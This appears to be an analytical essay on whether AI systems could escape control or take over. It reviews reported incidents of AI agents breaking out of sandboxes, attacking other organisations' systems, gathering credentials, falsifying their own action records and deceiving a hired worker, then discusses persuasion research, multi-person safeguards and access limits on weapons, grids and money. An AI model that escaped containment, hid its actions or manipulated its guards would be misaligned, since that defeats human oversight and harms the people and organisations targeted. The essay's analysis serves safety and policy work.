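| OpenAI's message board | 12 May | Late May, in part | One team saw it, but the response fell short |
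| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| Anthropic's three cases | April, for the earliest | 24 July | Review of old test runs |
| AISI's 10 runs | 25 July | 28 July | Unusual data leaving the test system |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Review of old runs |

OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing before it contacted them.

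### Bad tests, or a warning about any test?

Much of the evidence supports a reassuring interpretation, that these tests were badly run and the companies can fix them. Anthropic and Meta could have prevented their incidents by checking that the internet was off. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, to tell the model what it must not touch, and to monitor every run as it happens.

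Companies may also be able to fix part of the cause in training. To see what careless training would do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This suggests that removing flawed tasks helps, though Anthropic admits that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks.

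On the other reading, the particular mistakes hardly matter, because a capable enough system will always find one. OpenAI's case is the best evidence for this. The company had tested its sandbox, but agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, and did so again on the day the repaired service came back.

The number of runs makes this worse. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. If each run independently has a probability p of ending this way, the chance of at least one such run among N is

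1 − (1 − p)^N.

At Anthropic's rate of one escape in 23,500 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be about 35 percent over 10,000 runs and almost 99 percent over 100,000, if runs were independent. Real runs are not independent, since one open connection can affect thousands of them at once, and Anthropic has closed the one it found. But a company that trains and tests agents billions of times needs a far lower failure rate.

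The reassuring reading fits most of these cases better. Only OpenAI's agents are known to have defeated a barrier that the company had tested. The others mostly used connections that someone had left open, and AISI's agents didn't have to escape at all. But the reading is much less convincing as a forecast, because people can repair only the flaws they notice, and they noticed these agents partly because the agents were clumsy. They crashed a service, sent tens of thousands of messages and wrote their plans down in plain English.

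Later agents may hide their actions better. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

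The incidents are unlikely to have all been publicity stunts to show off the models' abilities, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. OpenAI disclosed that it had missed warnings, a government institute reported an incident that reflected badly on itself, and the Medicare breach damaged OpenAI's relations with a national government.

### Did any agent want power?

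There is no good evidence that any of these agents sought power for its own sake. In its cases, Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the challenge they had been given. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly about the scorer.

The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also relied heavily on the written reasoning of the agents they were investigating, which may not be a complete record of why those agents acted.

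Two cases come closer to power-seeking. OpenAI reports that some agents on the message board stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to what they called the "collective". AI Productivity's *AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto* reports that an experimental agent called ROME used the chips it was training on to mine cryptocurrency. Mining makes money, which is useful for almost any goal, but training can also reinforce odd behaviour like this in an agent that doesn't want money. The OpenAI case is better documented, and those agents still seem to have been collecting access and credentials to pass a test.

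That is only partly reassuring, because Bostrom's argument never required an AI to value power for its own sake, only to find it useful for some other goal. These agents found other people's passwords and servers useful for passing a test. They took little in pursuit of a small goal, but a system that behaved the same way with a larger goal would have reason to take more.

None of the agents was a superintelligence, and none gained lasting physical power. Their own programs apparently stayed where their operators had put them. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that no agents left OpenAI's network, and Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out. The agents reached data, accounts and servers, but no factories, weapons or power stations. Even small purchases could be too hard for them. Mythos 5 needed to buy a phone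 number to open an email account, but it tried several ways to get the money and all of them failed.

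## Could an AI persuade or hire people to act for it?

The most common objection to physical barriers is that an AI can persuade or hire people to act for it. Mythos 5 failed to buy a phone number, but a person could have bought one for it in a few minutes. Similarly, every locked server room has people who can unlock it, and an AI could get one of them to do so.

An AI could get people to act for it in four ways. It could persuade a guard to knowingly break a rule for it. It could deceive a user into taking a harmful step that seems harmless. It could pay a worker, who may never ask what the job is for. Or it could win supporters who understand what it wants and want it too. Better training might help a guard resist, and independent checks might expose a deception, but neither does much to stop a supporter.

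### Yudkowsky's AI-box games

The argument about guards goes back to role-playing games that Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. People kept telling him that a sealed AI would be harmless as long as its keepers refused to let it out. He thought a superhuman AI would make them want to release it, and offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him in a private text chat for at least two hours and would win $10 for keeping the AI in, or $20 in the second game.

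Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after two games, though he says he followed the AI's side of them in both. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words doesn't count, because the gatekeeper must decide to let the AI out. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and can't consult real friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer first, or a week to think, the AI player can declare that the cure has arrived or that the week has passed.

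By his own account, Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He later played three more against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he won. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky's reason was that anyone who read a winning argument would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. He has disclosed only that he used no special trick. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of giving in.

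Three wins in five games is very little data. Even if the five players were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't random, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, some of these resolved people gave in to a mere human, which counts against the idea that a firm resolve to say no is enough.

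The games are a poor guide to what a real guard would do. The gatekeepers knew there was no AI, and in the first two games letting it out cost them almost nothing. A real guard would have far more to fear, but a real AI could also offer a real cure. The AI player's two losses both came when the gatekeepers had thousands of dollars at stake. Higher stakes might make people harder to persuade, or this might be a coincidence. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't check whether the winning arguments depended on the setting being a game. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have decided that letting the AI out would usefully warn the public about AI. A real guard could also take a week away from the AI to think.

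### How well language models persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the change. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

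The next year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, but they were still less persuasive than it was.

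When the AI was slowed to the coached debaters' typing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, it did exactly as well as they did. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation at that pace, down from about 37 at full speed. A slow, narrow text channel could therefore help people guard a boxed AI, since it would apparently remove the advantage that today's models have over the best human persuaders. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a world-class debater, and a superintelligence might need fewer words to persuade someone.

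Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about guards, who need to stay persuaded only long enough to open a door.

Slow, hidden persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. Four in ten people in the hidden condition never encountered an argument. Users also rated the chatbot as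 slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. However, a guard may have to talk to the AI every day about what it is trying to get, which is closer to the open conversation.

Deceiving people doesn't seem harder than informing them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against. The participants in the debating experiment were similarly bad at noticing false claims.

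An AI loses influence if people catch it lying. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at steering people towards both right and wrong quiz answers. However, people followed its advice less as its unreliability became obvious. An AI that planned to deceive its users about something important might therefore do best to be honest with them about everything before that.

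Crude manipulation may not make an AI much more persuasive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30 percent of its replies when told to, and in 9 percent when given only the goal of persuading people. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds.

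### From changing an opinion to breaking a serious rule

Shifting someone's opinion on a public policy question by ten points is very different from getting a security officer to connect a sealed server to the internet. The officer could lose their job and perhaps go to prison, and has been warned that the AI may try this. No published experiment closely reproduces this situation, for ethical reasons.

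Some experiments do measure actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the debating project, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. However, signing a petition and donating up to £1 take little effort or money, and both are legal and respectable.

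The petition study also gives a reason not to infer actions from opinions. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. A much smaller experiment with 53 people, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), had a similar result. A chatbot shifted participants' moral judgments, and the shift was larger two weeks later, but it didn't affect their views on punishment.

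In the petition study, the AI changed behaviour mostly among people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for willing supporters may therefore not need to convert anybody. It could find people who half agree with it and get them to act. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and if one in 100,000 were ready to help, that would be thousands of people, whereas an AI in a sealed room could recruit only its guards. But few of those thousands would have access to anything important, and the AI's operators could search the many conversations needed to recruit them.

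The best-known evidence that ordinary people will do something terrible on request comes from an experiment the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how he recruited 40 men to help with what they thought was a study at Yale University. An experimenter told them to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the men didn't know were fake. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper on chatbots, reports that 65 percent went all the way to 450 volts. In other versions of the experiment, this fell to about 20 percent when the experimenter left the room, about 10 percent when two fellow participants refused, and almost zero when two experimenters disagreed.

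Milgram's volunteers obeyed the person in charge, whereas a guard who frees an AI defies the people in charge. The experiment is therefore a poor model of an AI persuading a guard. It is a better model of an AI deceiving a user, for example by sending orders that seem to come from a manager, and it would also apply to an AI that a company had openly put in charge of staff. Even then, the AI would usually give its orders from outside the room.

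### Asking three people instead of one

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at RAND, accept that an AI could get around technical safeguards through people, but argue that this is unreliable because persuasion can always fail and the attempt might be detected. They suggest making persuasion even harder by requiring several people to authorize an action, or by splitting a secret between them.

A secret can be split into shares so that any single share is useless on its own. Suppose the key to a server room is the number 7, and three guards each get one point on the line y = 7 + 3x: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two guards can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One guard alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a version of this with much larger numbers, and a curve instead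 of a line if three or more people must agree.

Suppose an action needs the consent of three guards, each of whom would yield to the AI with probability 0.2. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three yield is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or one in 125. An AI that could try again and again would eventually succeed, so a lot depends on whether guards report the attempts they resist. Suppose the AI approaches the guards one at a time and starts afresh after any refusal that goes unreported. If r is the share of refusals that guards report, and one report is enough to stop the AI, its overall chance of success is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.992r).

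| Share of refusals that guards report | Chance that the AI wins over all three before a report |
|---|---|
| All | 0.8% |
| Half | 1.6% |
| One in ten | 7.5% |
| One in a hundred | 45% |

This supports RAND's emphasis on detection. Guards still provide quite good protection if they report only half of the manipulation attempts they resist, but not if they dismiss them all without reporting any. They might stay silent because they are embarrassed, or because a skilful request doesn't look like manipulation.

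The bigger weakness is the assumption that the guards yield independently. Guards who went through the same training and read the same news may share beliefs, such as a fear that a hostile country is about to build a more dangerous AI. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI finds an argument that works on everyone with that background, and that otherwise each guard yields independently with probability 0.11. Each guard still yields about 20 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all three yield is now about 10 percent, more than twelve times the 0.8 percent it would be if they were fully independent.

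Shared information can be worse. If all three guards rely on one screen and the AI can falsify what it shows, the same deception can fool them all, and the chance that all three yield goes back up to 20 percent. The guards also share a reason to yield if the company loses money every day the AI stays locked up. Each may also check less carefully because two others are supposed to be checking. If that raised each guard's chance of yielding to 50 percent, all three would yield one time in eight.

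An organisation can reduce these problems by choosing guards with different employers and sources of information, and by keeping at least one of them from ever talking to the AI. The guards probably also need a way to talk to one another that the AI can't join, because Milgram's volunteers found it much easier to refuse when they saw others refuse. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but left it to others to run. The AI could speak to each gatekeeper secretly, and the gatekeepers could tell one another about these conversations, truthfully or not. Running this version with one of today's models as the AI would be cheap and more informative than another two-player game.

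### AI agents that hire people

Once an AI has some access to the outside, a committee can't guard everyone the AI might pay. AI agents already recruit people, mostly with their owners' approval. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that another agent advertised for a barista at the company's café, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

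The shop's workers knew about the arrangement. Felix Johnson, who answered Luna's advertisement on the job site Indeed, told NBC News that he had worried that the job was a scam and was then "a little jarred" to find that an AI had hired him. His legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees the staff's pay. After months of warnings and extra training, Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

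On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people list their skills and location, and AI agents find them and assign them tasks without such an employer in between. The agents pay in stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency whose value is meant to stay fixed, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists tasks such as making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events.

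There seem to be far more willing workers than jobs. According to the founder's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user. That is the site's income, not the workers' pay, but a reporter who looked for work there earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). A surplus of workers would make it easier for an AI with money to hire people.

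RentAHuman is open about AI agents doing the hiring, but workers who know that their boss is an AI may still not know who runs it or what the job is for. Other people have helped an AI without knowing it was one. In a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in 2023, the model, with some help from its testers, got a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Mythos 5's attempt to pass off invented people as real was more elaborate, but the software maintainer it tried to fool refused.

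None of these workers did anything seriously wrong, and an AI with a harmful plan might not need them to. It could pay one person to collect a parcel, another to rent a storage unit and a third to connect some equipment, and none of them would be breaking a rule or have a reason to refuse. Dividing the work this way avoids having to persuade a guard, but it only works for plans made up of steps that look innocent. It also leaves a trail of advertisements, messages and payments, and each new worker might mention the job to someone.

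## Can weapons, laboratories, machines and money be kept out of its reach?

Paid helpers can collect parcels and rent storage units, but a takeover would require things that strangers usually can't get by asking, such as weapons, working laboratories, heavy machinery and large sums of money. Armies, regulators, factory owners and banks already keep these from most people, and could keep them from AI systems too. These barriers would still help if an AI escaped from a sealed data centre, because they protect the resources themselves and don't depend on confining the AI.

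### Affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety lab Apollo Research, offer a practical method for restricting an AI's access. They note that researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI escape human control and how strong those abilities would have to be, so a rule that depends on measuring them is hard to apply today. But anyone who deploys an AI can decide where it is used and what it can access without resolving that disagreement.

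The method begins with the deployment context, meaning what the AI does and where. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army can do little damage, while one that helps choose targets could do a great deal. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a failure would be severe and could spread before people had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research.

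What an AI can do depends partly on its affordances and permissions. To post on a social media site, for example, it needs both a connection to the site, which is an affordance, and permission to write posts rather than only read them. For both affordances and permissions, Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, an established rule in computer security that a user or program should get only the access its task requires.

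Stix and colleagues work through the case of an AI that manages someone's email. It doesn't need internet access to answer messages, or permission to delete them, since archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. It can see when the user is busy without seeing why. The user can let it attach files only from one folder that only the user can fill, or require approval before it sends anything. None of these limits inconveniences the user much. Stix and colleagues advise repeating the exercise whenever the AI or its job changes, and allowing for the possibility that a more advanced AI might persuade people to give it more access. They would refuse some kinds of access, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

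### An AI in a power-grid control room

A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and a fault in one place can black out a whole region within minutes, so it is plainly a high-stakes context. Suppose a grid company wants an AI to save fuel and prevent overloads. Least privilege might give it the following access:

| | What the AI gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Demand, weather, power flows and line temperatures | Readings arrive over a one-way link, with no passwords or staff records |
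| Recommend | Which power stations to start, and when to repair a line | An engineer enters the command on a separate computer |
| Do | Raise or lower the output of grid batteries by up to 2 megawatts each | The batteries' own controllers reject anything larger |
| Never do | Open circuit breakers, change protection settings or update software | The AI has no connection to this equipment |

Besides limiting each battery, the company would have to cap the total change across all of them, and enforce that cap with equipment the AI can't reprogram. If the grid had 500 batteries and the AI changed the output of each by 2 megawatts at once, supply would change by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The relays that disconnect an overloaded line should keep working even if the AI's computers fail or send nonsense.

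Recommendations are harder to limit, because people act on them, as they do on an oracle's answers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that other software can also act on recommendations, and warn that narrow permissions alone don't establish safety. An engineer who has seen 10,000 good recommendations will probably stop checking them carefully. The company could have a separate program simulate each recommendation before anyone carries it out. It could also occasionally insert a bad recommendation to test whether the engineer is still paying attention.

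### Nuclear command

The barriers around nuclear weapons are much older than modern AI. American weapons have coded locks, and at least two people must act together at critical steps. The armed forces enforce these rules on themselves. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment isn't a treaty, provides for no inspections, and covers two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons.

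American law followed a month later. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require positive human action. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

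That July, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues had proposed broader wording to the U.S. Congress (2024). Their amendment would have kept a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The enacted policy protects the execution of the decision, but Encode says it allows AI in early warning, which informs the decision. This leaves a large gap, because an AI that could falsify what a president sees on a screen would not need permission to launch anything. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An officer in his position today might ask an AI for a second opinion.

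AI is already entering missile early-warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data with AI, and that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks. This could make accidental war less likely, because technical failures have caused several past false alarms and AI might recognise a broken sensor sooner than a person would. However, deciding whether a launch is an attack also takes political and military judgment, which an AI may lack.

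Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them, and gives an example from conventional war. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to identify potential targets much more quickly. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

Arms-control groups think the safeguards lag behind the technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems could fail now that AI is becoming part of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for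 limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would actually ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it too wouldn't cover AI in early-warning systems.

### DNA synthesis and automated laboratories

RAND's researchers thought an engineered disease was one of the more plausible routes to extinction. An AI that had designed a pathogen would still need somebody to make it. Biologists routinely order DNA by post from companies that make it, so these companies are an obvious chokepoint. Many compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

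Screening DNA orders is voluntary in much of the world. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have agreed to do it. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The main weakness is uneven coverage. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less, and some laboratories now own machines that print DNA. A law that applied to every seller of DNA and of the machines would fix much of this.

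Automated laboratories could give an AI a quick way to run physical experiments, which Luuk assumes it lacks. Customers send instructions over the internet, and robots mix the liquids and measure the results. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of reactions for Ginkgo's robots, lowering the cost of producing a protein.

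The barrier here is mostly the laboratory's own policy on which customers it accepts and what its robots may handle. Governments license work with the most dangerous pathogens, but they wrote those rules with human scientists in mind. A laboratory can still require a person at critical steps, for example by having a biologist approve any new organism and load it by hand. Such approvals slowed even the superintelligent agent in Luuk's simulation, and they give someone a chance to ask what an experiment is for.

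### Armed and industrial machines

A bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select or engage targets without further human involvement. American forces may use such weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it.

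No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons, but Congress has begun to consider rules for them. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The Senate bill on nuclear launch would also write into law a requirement for human judgment and supervision when autonomous weapons use lethal force. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported some progress on rules of this kind. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules in the next defence act.

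The risk of takeover depends more on who can command a large number of autonomous weapons at once than on whether one will hit the wrong person, the subject of much of the public debate. A general who wanted to seize a country would have to persuade thousands of soldiers, many of whom might refuse, whereas ten thousand drones on one network would obey whoever controlled it. An army could reduce this risk by giving each unit its own keys, so that one break-in doesn't capture the whole force, and by having soldiers arm the weapons by hand. An army at war may abandon both precautions because they make the drones slower to use.

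Factories have physical safeguards that work regardless of who sends the commands. If a worker's hand breaks a beam of light in front of a metal press, the press stops, whatever its program was about to do. Safety regulators require such devices, and EU rules due to apply from January 2027 will also cover safety components that use machine learning. But manufacturers increasingly connect safety equipment to networks so that engineers can monitor it remotely. In 2017, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, hackers reached the controllers meant to shut down equipment before an accident. The plant stopped and nobody was hurt. Still, a safeguard that an attacker can reprogram offers much less protection than a mechanical or hard-wired one.

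### Money and legal standing

Banks have to identify their customers, and regulators fine them heavily if they don't. An AI has no identity documents, so any account it uses belongs to a person or company that is responsible for it. Companies still let AI agents spend money. Stix and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agent Operator, told only to find the cheapest dozen eggs, bought a dozen for $31. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything.

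The egg purchase shows why training is a poor substitute for a permission that somebody else enforces. A card that pays only after its owner confirms the purchase on a phone would have declined the transaction, whatever the agent decided. Visa, Mastercard and Google announced systems in 2025 that tie an agent's payments to limits its user has approved. These should work fairly well for shopping, but they do less to constrain an agent that runs a business and has good reason to make hundreds of payments a day.

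Cryptocurrency is a bigger gap, because any person or program with a wallet's secret key can spend its contents. Exchanges usually identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but an AI may not need to do that. RentAHuman, for example, lets AI agents pay people directly in stablecoins.

An AI could also try to act through a company, which can own land, sign contracts and hire staff. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under American law, a person could set up a company whose rules hand every decision to software, then leave it with no human owner. Other scholars doubt that courts would recognise such a company. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, which would stop an AI from owning a factory in its own name. These laws would do much less to stop an AI from controlling a factory through a human owner who does what it suggests.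 Judging by the hired helpers described in the previous section, such an owner might not be very difficult to find.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would instead give AI limited rights to own property and make contracts. They argue that an AI with these rights would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate. This resembles the incentive methods on Bostrom's list. It seems more promising for an AI that would probably fail if it tried to take over. A superintelligence that expected to succeed could take everything, and its legal earnings would help to pay for the attempt.

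### Arguing that an AI cannot move a machine

The grid company might have to convince a regulator that its AI can't open a circuit breaker. Engineers make such arguments in a safety case, a document that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that safety cases make about AI. Some are capability-limited claims, which say that a system is safe because it can't do a particular thing. The paper's example for machinery is "System X cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment."

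Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that come from controls around the AI from limits inside it. Lacking a connection to a circuit breaker is an external limit, while refusing to open breakers because of training is an internal one. A separate filter that blocks the command is also an external limit, even though it may look to the user like a refusal by the AI. External limits are generally easier to prove because an inspector can check physical connections but can't read a model's intentions.

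For the grid, the argument might go like this:

1. A breaker moves only when it receives a command from the control-room computer or when someone operates it by hand.
2. The AI's computer has no connection to the control-room computer, and the AI has no password for it.
3. No program takes the AI's recommendations and carries them out automatically.
4. Nobody can change any of this without a review.
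5. The AI therefore can't open a breaker by itself.

If the first four statements are true, the conclusion follows no matter how intelligent the AI is. The company's evidence could include wiring inspections, attempts by hired hackers to get through, and a mathematical check of the rules that decide which commands the software accepts. Lee and colleagues add that such a check is reliable only to the extent that the installed system matches the one engineers verified. An argument based on external controls also depends on nobody stealing the AI's program or modifying it to get around those controls.

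Because of the word "direct", the example claim would remain true even if an engineer approved every recommendation without reading it, and the AI would then control the breakers in practice. A good safety case would have to cover the engineer as well. It would also have to stay up to date, since a technician might later connect two computers to save time. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance after a system was in use.

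Some developers rely instead on the AI's own limitations. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not secretly cause severe harm. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a good understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity. But this type of argument gets weaker as models improve, and by definition it can't apply to a superintelligence.

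*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches a safety case for a robot whose software an AI helps to write. The case combines a claim that the AI can't scheme, checks to catch bad code, and physical controls to prevent harm if any gets through. According to the paper, later versions are expected to drop the claim that the AI can't scheme, and the figure of less than 1 in 40,000 still needs more justification.

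If each of the three protections failed independently about once in 34 times, all three would fail together about once in 40,000. Without the claim of inability, the other two would fail together about once in 1,200. To bring that back to once in 40,000, each could fail only about once in 200 times. As AI improves, physical controls therefore have to become more reliable just to keep the total risk the same.

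### Which rules experts favoured

A regulator can demand a safety case only if the law allows it to. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study of which legal and policy measures might make developers more careful. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning the group's views. Twenty-four American specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025.

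The experts weren't optimistic about most of the measures. They thought the most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They saw the least promise in mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors. They became more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest focusing on measures that don't need the federal government, and on near-term improvements such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

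These results help forecast American politics but are weaker evidence about which rules would work best. The experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a measure could score badly because they expected Congress to reject it. They also answered more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and those break-ins may have changed some minds. The study covered incentives for AI developers, while many of the barriers around dangerous equipment belong to banks, laboratories and grid companies, which governments already regulate.

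### Competition and the "state of vulnerability"

The main objection to access restriction is that people will abandon it. A company that lets its AI act without approval will often be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't. Armies have an even stronger motive, because they may lose a battle if their drones wait for human approval and the enemy's don't. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut ties with Anthropic because the company refused to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

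Companies may also take risks whose costs fall mostly on other people. Suppose that giving an AI control of the breakers saves the grid company $10 million a year but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a blackout that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so this is a bad bargain for society. But if the company would never have to pay more than $2 billion, its own expected loss is only $2 million a year. Managers who understand the risk could still accept it, because the company would come out $8 million a year ahead.

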